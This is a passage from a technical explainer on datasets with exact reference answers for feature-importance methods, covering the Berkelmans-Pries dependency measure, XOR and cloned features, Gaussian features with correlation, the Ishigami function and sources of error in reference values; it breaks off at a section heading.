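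Berkelmans and colleagues prove that this dependency is 0 exactly when $X$ and $Y$ are independent, and 1 when $X$ determines $Y$. Adding features never lowers it, and renaming the categories doesn't change it. It is also asymmetric. If $X$ is a random whole number from 1 to 4 and $Y$ records whether it is odd, the dependency of $Y$ on $X$ is 1, but that of $X$ on $Y$ is 2/3.

They also added an unusual requirement. If $X$ displays one of several independent variables, chosen at random, then the dependency of each variable on $X$ should equal the probability of choosing it. Suppose a friend tosses two fair coins, picks one at random and reports how it landed, without saying which coin it was. The report matches the first coin three times in four, and the formula gives a dependency of ½, as required. The share of variance explained is only ¼, and the uncertainty coefficient, which is the share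 of the outcome's uncertainty (measured in bits) that knowing $X$ removes, is 0.19. The requirement therefore rules out both of these popular alternatives, so someone who doesn't find it compelling has less reason to prefer the new measure.

Pries and colleagues point out that the measure can also miss an improvement in predictions. In their example, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are fair bits, and the overall chance of $Y=1$ is 0.5. When $X_2=0$, the chance is 0.75 whatever $X_1$ is. When $X_2=1$, it is 0.375 if $X_1=0$ and 0.125 if $X_1=1$. Someone who knows only $X_2$ would predict a chance of 0.75 or 0.25, each 0.25 away from the overall chance, and the dependency is 0.5. Learning $X_1$ as well improves the predictions when $X_2=1$, but the two new chances are 0.125 and 0.375 below the overall chance, which still averages 0.25, so the dependency stays at 0.5. For a yes-or-no outcome, new information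 raises the dependency only if it separates cases above the overall rate from cases below it. A feature can therefore improve predictions without adding to the dependency of the features already known, whereas explained variance would increase in this example. Pries and colleagues are unsure how this affects the importance scores.

The Berkelmans-Pries importance method sets $v(S)=\mathrm{Dep}(Y \mid S)$ and computes each feature's Shapley value. The scores sum to the dependency of the outcome on the full feature set.

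### XOR, with and without a clone

The simplest interesting dataset is the two-coin rule from the previous section, known as XOR ("exclusive or"). $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent fair bits, and $Y$ is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the records.

Neither bit alone changes the chance of $Y=1$, but the two together determine the outcome, so $v(\{1\})=v(\{2\})=0$ and $v(\{1,2\})=1$. The bit that comes first adds 0 and the bit that comes second adds 1. Each bit is second in one of the two orders, which gives

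$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=\tfrac12,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12.$$

Each bit has a marginal importance of 0 and a conditional importance of 1, so ½ is the correct answer only if importance is defined as the Shapley value.

If we add a clone of $X_1$, the original and the clone together still give no information about $Y$. A set of features has the value 1 if it contains $X_2$ and at least one copy of $X_1$, and 0 otherwise. In each ordering of the features, the feature that completes such a set receives all the credit.

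| Order | $X_1$ adds | Clone adds | $X_2$ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$, clone, $X_2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clone, $X_1$, $X_2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $X_1$, $X_2$, clone | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clone, $X_2$, $X_1$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $X_2$, $X_1$, clone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $X_2$, clone, $X_1$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

The score of $X_2$ is now four times that of $X_1$, even though the rule is symmetric in the two bits. As the correlation between $Z$ and its proxy approaches 1, the Shapley values in the earlier product example approach the same three numbers.

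### The probability dataset

XOR has only one pair of correct scores. Pries and colleagues use a hidden switch $S$ to build a family of datasets in which the correct score can be any number between 0 and 1. The switch equals 1 with probability $p$ and 2 with probability $1-p$, and it selects the feature that determines the outcome. The features are $X_i = Z_i + (S-1)$, where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 2. The outcome is $Y=\lfloor X_S/2 \rfloor$, which is half the selected feature, rounded down.

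| Switch | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $Y$ | Share of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $p/4$ |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | $p/4$ |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | $p/4$ |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | $p/4$ |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | $(1-p)/4$ |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | $(1-p)/4$ |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | $(1-p)/4$ |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | $(1-p)/4$ |

The switch is not a column in the dataset, but either feature reveals its value, because both features are even when the switch is 1 and odd when it is 2. The outcome is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for either value of the switch, so knowing the switch alone does not help predict the outcome.

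An informal argument gives the importance of $X_1$. Suppose someone sees only $X_1$. If it is even, which happens with probability $p$, the switch is at 1 and they can tell $Y$ for certain from $X_1$. If it is odd, $X_2$ determines $Y$, and $X_1$ provides no information about it. Since $X_1$ determines $Y$ in a fraction $p$ of the records and is useless in the rest, its importance is plausibly $p$.

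The formula agrees. An even value of $X_1$ moves the two probabilities from ½ and ½ to 1 and 0, a total shift of 1, and an odd value causes no shift, so $\mathrm{UD}(X_1,Y)=p$. Since $\mathrm{UD}(Y,Y)=2(1-\tfrac14-\tfrac14)=1$, the value of $X_1$ alone is $p$. In the same way, the value of $X_2$ alone is $1-p$, and both features together have the value 1. Hence

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(p-0)+\tfrac12\big(1-(1-p)\big)=p,\qquad \phi_2=1-p.$$

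$X_1$ adds $p$ whether it comes first or second, so its marginal, conditional and Shapley importance are equal even though the features are dependent. Few constructed datasets give the same answer under all three definitions, so a wrong score here is harder to excuse by appealing to a different one. Pries and colleagues use eleven versions, with $p$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

### A three-bit number and its clone

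In the next dataset, three fair bits are the binary digits of a number from 0 to 7, $Y = X_1 + 2X_2 + 4X_3$. All eight values of $Y$ are equally likely, so the largest possible shift is $2(1-\tfrac18)=\tfrac74$.

Someone who knows one bit can rule out four outcomes, and the other four rise from a probability of ⅛ to ¼. Each of the eight probabilities moves by ⅛, for a total shift of 1 and a value of $1 \div \tfrac74=\tfrac47$. With two bits, two outcomes remain at ½ each. Their probabilities rise by ⅜ each, the other six fall by ⅛ each, and the total shift of $\tfrac32$ gives a value of $\tfrac67$. Three bits have the value 1. The first bit to arrive therefore adds $\tfrac47$, the second $\tfrac27$ and the third $\tfrac17$. Each bit is equally likely to be first, second or third, so its score is

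$$\tfrac13\left(\tfrac47+\tfrac27+\tfrac17\right)=\tfrac13.$$

If we add a clone of $X_1$, one might expect the original and the clone to split this third and get $\tfrac16$ each. The exact answer is higher. $X_1$ adds something only when it comes before its clone, which leaves four sets that can precede it: the empty set, $\{X_2\}$, $\{X_3\}$ and $\{X_2,X_3\}$. With four features, the Shapley weights of these sets are $\tfrac14$, $\tfrac1{12}$, $\tfrac1{12}$ and $\tfrac1{12}$, so

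$$\phi_1=\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac47+2\cdot\tfrac1{12}\cdot\tfrac27+\tfrac1{12}\cdot\tfrac17=\tfrac{17}{84}\approx 0.202.$$

The clone gets the same score. $X_2$ and $X_3$ share the rest equally, with $\tfrac{25}{84}\approx 0.298$ each.

Cloning the bit raised its total importance from 0.333 to 0.405, summed over the two copies. In the XOR dataset, cloning $X_1$ lowered its total from ½ to ⅓. With two copies, one of them tends to come earlier in the order than a single feature would. This raises the total for the binary number, where the first bit adds the most, and lowers it for XOR, where the first feature adds nothing. Pries and colleagues prove that cloning a feature can never raise that feature's own score, and both examples are consistent with this, but the combined score of the copies can rise or fall.

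### Removing sampling noise with a fixed draw

A random sample of 1,000 records from the three-bit rule will not contain each combination equally often. In an example from Pries and colleagues, the counts ranged from 109 to 136. They avoid this with a "fixed draw", in which every combination appears in its exact proportion, in this case 125 times. The sample then has the same distribution as the population, so a method that only counts records makes no estimation error, and an unlucky sample cannot explain any incorrect score it gives.

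The fixed draw is especially important where the correct score is zero. The dependency adds up absolute differences, so a chance imbalance can only raise its estimate for an irrelevant feature, and raises it severely when there are too few records for the number of possible combinations. The dataset sizes allow exact proportions. Three irrelevant bits and a separate random outcome bit have 16 combinations, and 1,000 is not divisible by 16, so the datasets that consist only of irrelevant features have 2,000 records, again with 125 for each combination. In the probability dataset with $p=0.1$, exact proportions require 25 records for each of the first four rows and 225 for each of the others.

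Some methods make random choices of their own, so some randomness remains in their scores. On a version of the binary-number data that contained both a clone and a copy of the outcome, one random forest gave the two identical bits scores of 12.1 and 11.7 in one run and 11.4 and 12.0 in the next. Only the complete table is exactly balanced, so a method that sets aside a random part of the records for evaluation also reintroduces small imbalances.

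Research on random forests has a similar dataset, which Leo Breiman and colleagues introduced in 1984. It describes the digits 0 to 9 on a seven-segment display. The outcome is the digit, with all ten equally likely, and the features are seven bits that record which segments are lit. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) prints the full table of ten rows. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) computed exact importances for a different target quantity, the one that impurity importance estimates when the trees choose their splits at random. A forest of 10,000 such trees gave matching scores. *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests* (2021) used both the full table and a random sample of 200 records, which correspond to a fixed and a random draw.

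The Berkelmans-Pries dependency is easy to compute for single segments. The lower right segment is dark only for the digit 2, so it separates that digit from the other nine and has a dependency of $(1-0.1^2-0.9^2)/(1-0.1)=0.2$. The lower left segment is lit for 0, 2, 6 and 8 and has a dependency of 0.533. Computing the seven Shapley values would require the values of all 128 subsets of segments, which is tedious by hand but trivial for a computer, and involves no estimation.

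### The other building blocks

Most of the remaining datasets in the collection modify the ones above or combine simple ingredients. Each ingredient can reveal a particular kind of fault.

| Ingredient | Example, with exact scores | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Fully informative feature | $Y^2$, added to the cloned binary number: 0.338, with 0.148, 0.148, 0.183 and 0.183 for the bits | Another feature scores higher than one that determines the outcome, or the total changes although no information was added |
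| Null feature | A random bit next to the XOR pair: ½, ½, 0 | Credit for noise |
| Null features only | Three random bits and an unrelated outcome: 0, 0, 0 | Scores that always sum to 1, even with nothing to explain |
| Constant | A column that contains only the number 1: 0 | Division by zero, as in a correlation with a column that never varies |
| Binned copies of the outcome | 10, 50 and 1,000 distinct values: 0.297, 0.342, 0.361 | A coarse copy scores higher than a finer one |
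| Missing partner | One XOR bit without the other: 0 | No change in a feature's score when its partner joins the dataset |
| Reordered columns | The same features in a different order: unchanged scores | Scores that depend on a column's position |

Null features in this collection add nothing to any set of other features, so an XOR bit does not count as null.

A feature that determines the outcome can still score low if other features provide some of the same information. $Y^2$ determines the outcome but scores only 0.338, because the bits receive the rest of the credit in orders where they come before it. If a dataset contains three features that each determine the outcome, each scores ⅓. A feature scores 1 only if it determines the outcome and every other feature is null, as in the dataset with one informative feature and two random bits.

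The outcome takes 1,000 equally spaced values between 0 and 1, and each binned copy rounds it down to a coarser grid. The value function gives a copy that divides the outcomes into groups with shares $q_1, q_2, \dots$ the value $(1-\sum_k q_k^2)/(1-\tfrac1{1000})$. For ten distinct values this is already 0.89, although someone who knows the copy usually has 111 candidates left for the outcome. This is why the coarsest copy scores 0.297 and the perfect one only 0.361. The scores are in this order because merging categories never raises a feature's score, as Pries and colleagues prove in general. The differences are small because of the chosen value function, since the same ten-value copy has an uncertainty coefficient of 0.32 and explains 0.99 of the variance.

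The derivations are a better source of rules for rebuilding the datasets than the list in the paper's appendix, which contains two apparent slips. The list gives the XOR bits the values 1 and 2, but the formula for $Y$ then produces three outcomes, 0, −1 and −4. With a clone, the scores would be 0.233, 0.233 and 0.533 instead of the published 0.167, 0.167 and 0.667. For the probability dataset, the list adds $S$ to the features where the derivation adds $S-1$. The outcome then depends on the switch, and at $p=0.1$ the first feature scores 0.133 instead of 0.1. Pries and colleagues count a score as correct if it is within 0.01 of the published value, so a method that computed its target perfectly would fail on data built from the list.

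### Which answers need this value function

Some of these answers would stay the same under a different value function. The table compares the dependency with two other value functions, both scaled so that complete knowledge of the outcome has the value 1.

| Dataset | Berkelmans-Pries dependency | Uncertainty coefficient | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
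| XOR with clone | 0.167, 0.167, 0.667 | 0.167, 0.167, 0.667 | 0.167, 0.167, 0.667 |
| Probability dataset, $p=0.7$ | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.3 |
| Three-bit number | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.048, 0.190, 0.762 |
| Three-bit number with clone | 0.202, 0.202, 0.298, 0.298 | 0.167, 0.167, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.024, 0.024, 0.190, 0.762 |

The XOR answer follows from symmetry and a fixed total, without Shapley's formula. The two bits are interchangeable, so their scores are equal, and if the scores also sum to 1, each must be ½. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020), in *Explaining the data or explaining a model?*, had already run several methods on XOR data, but checked only whether the two bits scored the same. Their own method computes Shapley values from distance correlation, a measure of dependence that reaches 1 only when the outcome is a linear function of the features. On XOR data this measure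 was 0.53, so each bit scored 0.265, whereas SHAP gave each bit 3.19. Pries and colleagues cited these two scores as an example of how widely methods can differ. Both methods score the bits equally, as they should, and differ only in the total they distribute.

When the XOR data includes a clone of $X_1$, symmetry and the total don't determine the scores. The two copies of $X_1$ must score the same and all three scores must sum to 1, but ¼, ¼ and ½ would meet both conditions. Shapley's averaging over orders is needed to get 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. The choice of value function hardly matters, because every set of features either determines the outcome or gives no information about it, and any function that assigns 1 to the first kind of set and 0 to the second gives the same scores. The same is true of the datasets that combine only fully informative and null features.

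In the probability dataset the features are not interchangeable unless $p=\tfrac12$, so the answer depends on the value assigned to a single feature on its own. The three value functions agree because $X_1$ either determines the outcome or gives no information about it, and all three average over these cases in the same way. This agreement depends on the use of odd and even numbers. If the features were plain bits and $Y$ were set to $X_1$ with probability 0.7 and to $X_2$ otherwise, with no indication of which was used, the dependency would give scores of 0.55 and 0.15, and explained variance would give 0.49 and 0.09.

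For the plain three-bit number, symmetry and a total of 1 are again enough to determine the importances, but the bits are interchangeable only if the outcomes are labels. If $Y$ is a quantity, confusing 0 with 4 is a worse error than confusing 0 with 1, and $X_3$ accounts for 76% of the variance, so a regression method that ranks $X_3$ far above $X_1$ is correct for that target.

The importances for the cloned binary number dataset depend most heavily on the value function. Even if the outcomes are treated as labels, symmetry and the total don't determine how much credit the two copies get together. The dependency gives them 0.405, because the first bit known is worth more than the second. The uncertainty coefficient gives them ⅓, because every new bit is worth the same under that measure. Neither answer follows from the data alone. A method that returns 0.167, 0.167, 0.333 and 0.333 has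 arguably made no mistake, but it doesn't match the published values.

The Berkelmans-Pries method reproduces every published answer because the answers come from applying its own definition to each table. The match confirms that the software is correct but does not support the definition. The XOR answers follow from the Shapley value and the fixed total alone, but 0.202 also depends on the choice of value function, and other choices would be reasonable.

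All 28 datasets also have a total importance of either 0, because the features carry no information about the outcome, or 1, because they determine it completely. The collection therefore has no example of a partly predictable outcome, which is the usual case in practice.

Pries and colleagues kept to discrete data because continuous values would have to be binned, and the binning affects the result. Berkelmans and colleagues demonstrated this with 5,000 samples of a uniform feature $X$ and an outcome equal to $X$ plus a little normal noise. The true dependency is about 0.621. The estimate was too high with few bins, fell close to the true value as the number of bins increased, and then rose again. Estimating smooth densities instead of using bins also worked well at one particular setting, but picking that setting required already knowing how the data were generated.

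## Continuous datasets with exact answers: Gaussian features and known functions

Temperature, income and blood pressure vary continuously, so no table can list every combination of their values. The sums behind $v(S)$ become integrals, most of which have no exact solution. But if the features are Gaussian (normally distributed), a few formulas replace the integrals, and for certain well-known test functions mathematicians have already solved them. In both cases the value function is explained variance, $v(S)=\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_S])$.

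### Linear rules with independent features

The rule $Y = 3X_1 + X_2$ plus noise is additive and its features are independent, so each feature's importance is its squared coefficient times its variance. If both features have variance 1, their importances are 9 and 1, or 90% and 10% of the explained variance. Owen and Prieur (2016) point out in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* that the choice of units has no effect. If $X_1$ changes from meters to centimeters, its standard deviation grows by a factor of 100 and its coefficient shrinks by the same factor.

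The local scores are just as simple. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, prove that the Shapley value of feature $j$ for one prediction is

$$\phi_j(x) = \beta_j\,(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j]).$$

Before $x_j$ is known, the best guess for it is its average. Learning its value changes the expected prediction by $\beta_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$. Because the features are independent, this change is the same whichever other features are already known, so the order of adding features does not affect the result. If both features have mean 0, a record with $x_1 = 0.2$ and $x_2 = 2$ has local scores of 0.6 and 2, so the feature that is less important globally accounts for most of this prediction.

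The variance of the local scores over all records is $\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j)$, which equals the global importance. The usual global SHAP score is the average of the absolute local scores. For Gaussian features, this average is proportional to $|\beta_j|$ times the standard deviation, so the shares in the example become 75% and 25%. Both answers are exact, so a 75% score differs from a 90% reference because they define importance differently, not because the score is wrong.

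### Adding correlation

Correlated features had long been a problem in sensitivity analysis, the field that studies which inputs drive the output of a computer simulation. Its standard technique splits the output's variance into a part for each input and each interaction. Owen and Prieur write that an extension of this technique to dependent inputs does not cover correlated Gaussian inputs and can give an input negative importance, which ranks it below an input that the function ignores. They recommend Shapley values instead. *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) credits Art Owen with introducing Shapley values to the field in 2014, with explained variance as the value function. Song, Nelson and Staum applied them to dependent inputs in 2016 and named them "Shapley effects".

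The two-feature case needs only one fact about Gaussian variables. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, the best guess for $X_2$ given $X_1$ is $\rho X_1$. For $Y=\beta_1X_1+\beta_2X_2$, the best prediction from $X_1$ alone is therefore $(\beta_1+\rho\beta_2)X_1$, and the values of the feature sets are

$$\begin{aligned}
v(\{1\}) &= (\beta_1+\rho\beta_2)^2,\\
v(\{2\}) &= (\beta_2+\rho\beta_1)^2,\\
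v(\{1,2\}) &= \beta_1^2+\beta_2^2+2\rho\beta_1\beta_2.
\end{aligned}$$

$X_1$ adds $v(\{1\})$ if it comes first and $v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\}) = \beta_1^2(1-\rho^2)$ if it comes second. The average is

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1^2\Big(1-\frac{\rho^2}{2}\Big)+\rho\beta_1\beta_2+\frac{\rho^2}{2}\beta_2^2,$$

and exchanging the subscripts gives $\phi_2$. The last term is credit that $X_1$ receives only for its correlation with $X_2$.

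If $\beta_1=1$ and $\beta_2=0$, the rule does not use $X_2$, yet $\phi_2=\rho^2/2$. At $\rho=0.9$, the unused feature gets 0.405 and the used one gets 0.595. The 0.405 is correct under this definition, whether or not a proxy should get such credit. (Owen and Prieur give the same general result, though their printed covariance matrix has zeros on the diagonal where it needs ones.)

A negative correlation can make two features far more useful together than apart. With $\beta_1=\beta_2=1$ and $\rho=-0.9$, the total variance is only 0.2, because the features mostly cancel. Either feature alone explains 0.01 of that 0.2, and adding the other explains the remaining 0.19. Each feature's Shapley value is the average of these two contributions, 0.10.

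With two features, the Shapley value is always the midpoint of marginal and conditional importance. With more features, it can fall outside the range between them, so the two are not reliable bounds for checking a calculation. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) shows this with $Y = X_1 + X_2X_3$, where $X_1$ and $X_3$ are correlated and $X_2$ is independent of both. If all variances are 1 and $\rho=0.7$, $X_3$ has a marginal importance of 0.49 and a conditional importance of 0.51, but a Shapley value of 0.58. The extra credit comes from the order $X_2, X_3, X_1$, where adding $X_3$ completes the product and also provides information about $X_1$, which has not yet been added.

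For a linear rule with any number $d$ of correlated Gaussian features, Owen and Prieur prove that

$$\phi_j=\frac1d\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(X_j,\;\sum_{k\notin S}\beta_kX_k\;\big|\;X_S\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(X_j\mid X_S)}.$$

The fraction on the right is the additional variance that $X_j$ explains once the features in $S$ are known. It is large if $X_j$ still varies with the unexplained part of the outcome. Conditional variances and covariances of Gaussian variables don't depend on the values of $X_S$, so each fraction is a single number that follows from the correlation matrix.

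### Local scores and curved rules

Correlation changes the local scores too. Aas and colleagues show that for a linear model, the expected prediction given some features is the model's output with each missing feature set to its expected value given the known ones. For two standardized Gaussian features this leads to

$$\phi_1(x)=\beta_1x_1+\frac{\rho}{2}\,(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2).$$

Suppose again that the rule is $Y=X_1$ and $\rho=0.9$. For a record with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=1.5$, $X_1$ scores 0.325 and $X_2$, which the rule doesn't use, scores 0.675. The interventional version gives 1 and 0, respectively.

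The variance of the unused feature's local scores is now 0.2025, only half its global importance. The covariance between a feature's local score and the prediction, however, still equals its global Shapley value, which here is $\mathrm{Cov}(\tfrac{\rho}{2}X_2, X_1)=\rho^2/2$. This identity holds for any function because the covariance between the best prediction from $S$ and the full prediction is $v(S)$, so averaging over orders gives the global score. A dataset designer can use it to check the derived local scores against the global ones.

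The effect of correlation also depends on the function. Owen and Prieur derive the exact answer for $Y=e^{\beta_1X_1+\beta_2X_2}$, the exponential of the linear combination. With $\beta_1=2$ and $\beta_2=1$, the share of $X_1$ is as follows.

| Correlation | Linear rule | Exponential rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.676 |
| 0.5 | 0.661 | 0.711 |
| 0.9 | 0.533 | 0.680 |
| 0.99 | 0.503 | 0.528 |

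As the correlation rises, the stronger feature's share falls steadily toward one half under the linear rule. Under the exponential rule, it first rises, then stays high until the features are nearly identical. Anyone who passes a linear rule's outcome through a nonlinear function therefore has to derive the answers again.

Owen and Prieur prove that replacing a feature with an invertible function of itself leaves every Shapley value unchanged, because the new feature carries the same information. A designer can therefore get a strongly skewed column by storing $e^{X_2}$ instead of $X_2$. The scores of 0.595 and 0.405 remain exact as long as the rule is still the same function of the original features.

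### The Ishigami function

Researchers in sensitivity analysis were testing their methods on functions with known answers well before feature importance became a topic in machine learning. A standard example is the function that Ishigami and Homma introduced in 1990,

$$Y=\sin X_1 + a\sin^2X_2 + b\,X_3^4\sin X_1,$$

where the three inputs are independent and uniform between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. The usual parameters are $a=7$ and $b=0.1$. There is no noise, so the inputs explain all the variance.

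The two terms that contain $X_1$ combine into $(1+bX_3^4)\sin X_1$. The average of $X_3^4$ is $\pi^4/5\approx19.48$, so the prediction from $X_1$ alone is $2.948\sin X_1$ plus a constant. The variance of a sine over a full period is ½, so $X_1$ alone explains a variance of $\tfrac12\times2.948^2=4.346$. The term in $X_2$ has variance $a^2/8=6.125$. $X_3$ alone explains nothing because $\sin X_1$ averages zero, but knowing $X_3$ as well as $X_1$ explains a further $8b^2\pi^8/225=3.374$. The total is 13.845, which agrees with the formulas in *The Ishigami function*, a page in the documentation of OpenTURNS, a software library for uncertainty analysis.

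The field's two standard measures are the Sobol' indices. The first-order index is marginal importance divided by the total variance, and the total index is conditional importance divided by the same variance. For independent inputs, Shapley values follow from a theorem by Owen, in which the inputs in each interaction share its variance equally.

| Share of variance | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | Sum |
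|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.314 | 0.442 | 0 | 0.756 |
| Shapley value | 0.436 | 0.442 | 0.122 | 1 |
| Total index | 0.558 | 0.442 | 0.244 | 1.244 |

$X_2$ is the most important input by the first-order index, but $X_1$ is the most important by the total index. The rankings differ because only the total index includes the interaction between $X_1$ and $X_3$, which it counts in full for both inputs. The Shapley value of $X_2$ is less than 0.007 above that of $X_1$, so a test based on ranks would mark a method wrong for ranking $X_1$ first, even if its error was tiny.

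The reversal also depends on the parameters. UQTestFuns, a collection of test functions, lists a second version in its *Ishigami Function* documentation, with $b=0.05$ and a weaker interaction, from a paper by Sobol' and Levitan. In this version, $X_1$ has a first-order index of 0.219 and a total index of 0.313, while $X_2$ has 0.687 on both, so $X_2$ ranks first on both indices. The correct ranking is therefore unclear if a test report names the function without its parameters.

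Software developers use these values to check their code. The documentation of the simulation package COMSOL lists first-order indices of 0.31391, 0.44241 and 0, and an example for the Python library UQpy prints the expected indices next to its estimates from 100,000 samples. Pries and colleagues later ran the same kind of check on importance methods, but the developers here, unlike developers of importance methods, all agree on which quantity each index should estimate.

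The exact solution relies on independent inputs. When Iooss and Prieur introduced a correlation between $X_1$ and $X_3$, they had no analytical values and compared two simulation procedures, each with about 730,000 function evaluations. Only $X_2$ still has an exact answer, because it is independent of the other two inputs and contributes a separate term. Its marginal, conditional and Shapley importance are all still 6.125.

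### Exact answers for fifty features

The same separation makes much larger datasets manageable. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen built datasets with up to 50 Gaussian features to compare prediction models. The largest have ten base features that enter the rule. Five of these each have a redundant partner, so only the average of the pair matters, and the other five each have a proxy. The remaining thirty features are noise. Features are correlated only within a pair.

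A brute-force Shapley calculation would need $v(S)$ for $2^{50}$ subsets, more than a quadrillion. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen avoid this because their rules are sums of terms that use separate, independent groups of features. The explained variance of a rule is therefore the sum of the explained variances of its terms. Shapley values also add across terms, and a feature outside a term gets zero from it. Each term of an additive rule involves at most two features. A term that multiplies two base features involves four, because the partner or proxy of each base feature is also included. The rule with five such products therefore requires $5\times16=80$ subset values.

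Each of these values still requires an explained variance, which the paper's appendix finds for curved terms from a covariance between two records. Let $T$ be a base feature, or the average of a redundant pair, with variance $a$, and suppose it enters the rule as $g(T)$. Let $t$ be the variance of the best prediction of $T$ from the features in $S$. Suppose two records share the values of those features and are otherwise drawn independently. Their values of $T$ are jointly Gaussian with covariance $t$. Their values of $g(T)$ vary together only because of what the records share, so the covariance of these values equals the variance that $S$ explains. This covariance has an exact formula for several choices of $g$.

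| Term $g(T)$ | Variance explained by $S$ | Unused proxy's Shapley share at $\rho=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| $T$ | $t$ | 0.405 |
| $T^2$ | $2t^2$ | 0.328 |
| $\sin 2T$ | $\tfrac12\big[e^{-4(a-t)}-e^{-4(a+t)}\big]$ | 0.234 |
| $\lvert T\rvert$ | $\tfrac2\pi\big[\sqrt{a^2-t^2}+t\arcsin(t/a)-a\big]$ | 0.308 |
| $T$ if positive, otherwise 0 | one quarter of ($t$ + the formula for $\lvert T\rvert$) | 0.379 |

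The last column follows from the formulas with $a=1$. A proxy predicts its base feature with $t=\rho^2=0.81$. The proxy's Shapley value is half of what it explains alone, because it adds nothing once the base feature is known. Its correct share ranges from 0.23 to 0.41 at the same correlation, because an approximate value of $T$ is less help in predicting a term that bends more sharply.

For a product of two independent quantities, $T_1T_2$, the explained variance is the product of their explained variances, $t_1t_2$. For example, let $T_1$ be the average of a redundant pair and $T_2$ a base feature with a proxy, both with $\rho=0.9$. Knowing one member of the pair gives $t_1=0.9025$, and knowing both gives 0.95. Knowing only the proxy gives $t_2=0.81$, and knowing the base feature gives 1. Combining the 16 products, one for each subset of the four features, with Shapley's weights gives exact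 scores of 0.230 for each member of the redundant pair, 0.303 for the base feature and 0.186 for its proxy. The scores sum to 0.95, the variance of the term, and adding 46 noise features would not change them.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen checked their formulas against simulations of the 10-feature datasets and confirmed that the Shapley values sum to the total. The method's weakness is that correlations must stay within small groups. If all 50 features were correlated, as measurements on the same patient often are, they would form a single group, and the sum in the Shapley formula would generally return to its full size.

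### Closed-form and numerical reference values

Where no formula exists, researchers calculate the reference answers numerically, and these have errors of their own. Katakam's benchmark of local scores uses both approaches. For its linear task the reference is the formula $\beta_j(x_j-\bar x_j)$, taken as an absolute value and scaled so that the scores sum to 1. For the two nonlinear tasks, Katakam multiplies each input by the slope of the true function, which he estimates with a central finite difference:

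$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_j}\approx\frac{s(x_j+h)-s(x_j-h)}{2h},\qquad h=10^{-4}.$$

This estimate has two sources of error. The first is the function's curvature, which contributes at most $h^2/6$ times the largest third derivative nearby. This error is below $2\times10^{-9}$ for the sine and cosine terms in the benchmark, and zero for squares and products of two features. The second is rounding. With the usual 16-digit arithmetic, the rounding error is around $10^{-12}$ for function values near 1. In the 7-digit arithmetic common in neural network software, it could approach $10^{-3}$, because subtracting two nearly equal function values loses most of the accurate digits. Irrelevant features still get exactly zero, since changing them does not affect the function.

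Even the larger of these errors is negligible compared with the effect of the choice of definition. One of the benchmark's functions is $x_0x_1+x_2$. At the point where all three inputs are 1, multiplying each input by its slope gives 1, 1 and 1, so each feature gets a third of the total. If the features are independent with mean 0, the interventional Shapley values are ½, ½ and 1, so $x_2$ gets half the total. The slope-based reference counts the product once for each of its factors, so a method that computes Shapley values exactly would not match it, even though the reference has almost no numerical error.

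References based on random sampling are much less precise. UQTestFuns compares the exact variance of the Ishigami function at $b=0.05$, which is 8.9169, with estimates from random samples. A sample of 1,000 points gave 8.5441, about 4% too low, and one of 10 million points gave 8.9163. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so each additional correct digit takes about a hundred times as many points. At $b=0.1$, a reference with a standard error of 0.01 would often put the Shapley values of $X_1$ and $X_2$ in the wrong order.

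Aas and colleagues used numerical integration for their experiments with three features, but needed random sampling for those with ten, where some of the integrals have nine dimensions. For their linear models with Gaussian features, the conditional-mean formula would have given exact values. In their experiments with a piecewise constant rule, they explained boosted trees, whose step-shaped predictions differ with each training run, so each fitted model needs its own reference values.

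Sampling error is most harmful when the correct score is zero or two scores are tied. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen treat every feature with a positive true importance, however small, as one that a method should find. With a sampled reference, some of the thirty noise features would get slightly positive values by chance and count as important. The two features in a redundant pair would also get slightly different scores, so a ranking test would reward methods for reproducing an order that arose by chance.

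## Cases in which the right answer is disputed

Researchers can agree on every step of a calculation and still disagree about which result is the correct importance. The table gives the importance of the first feature in four two-feature datasets, scaled so that both features together have the value 1.

| Dataset | Marginal | Conditional | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| A feature that determines the outcome, and its clone | 1 | 0 | ½ |
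| Probability dataset | $p$ | $p$ | $p$ |
| An unused feature whose correlation with the used one is $\rho$ (both Gaussian, linear rule) | $\rho^2$ | 0 | $\rho^2/2$ |

When the target is the XOR of two bits, neither bit predicts it alone, but together they determine it. When a feature that determines the target is duplicated, either copy is enough. Each feature has a Shapley value of ½ in both cases, so an analyst can't tell from that score alone whether deleting the feature would remove all of the predictive power or none of it. The probability dataset avoids this problem because its value function is additive, so each feature contributes the same amount whichever other features are known.

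### Features that the model does not use

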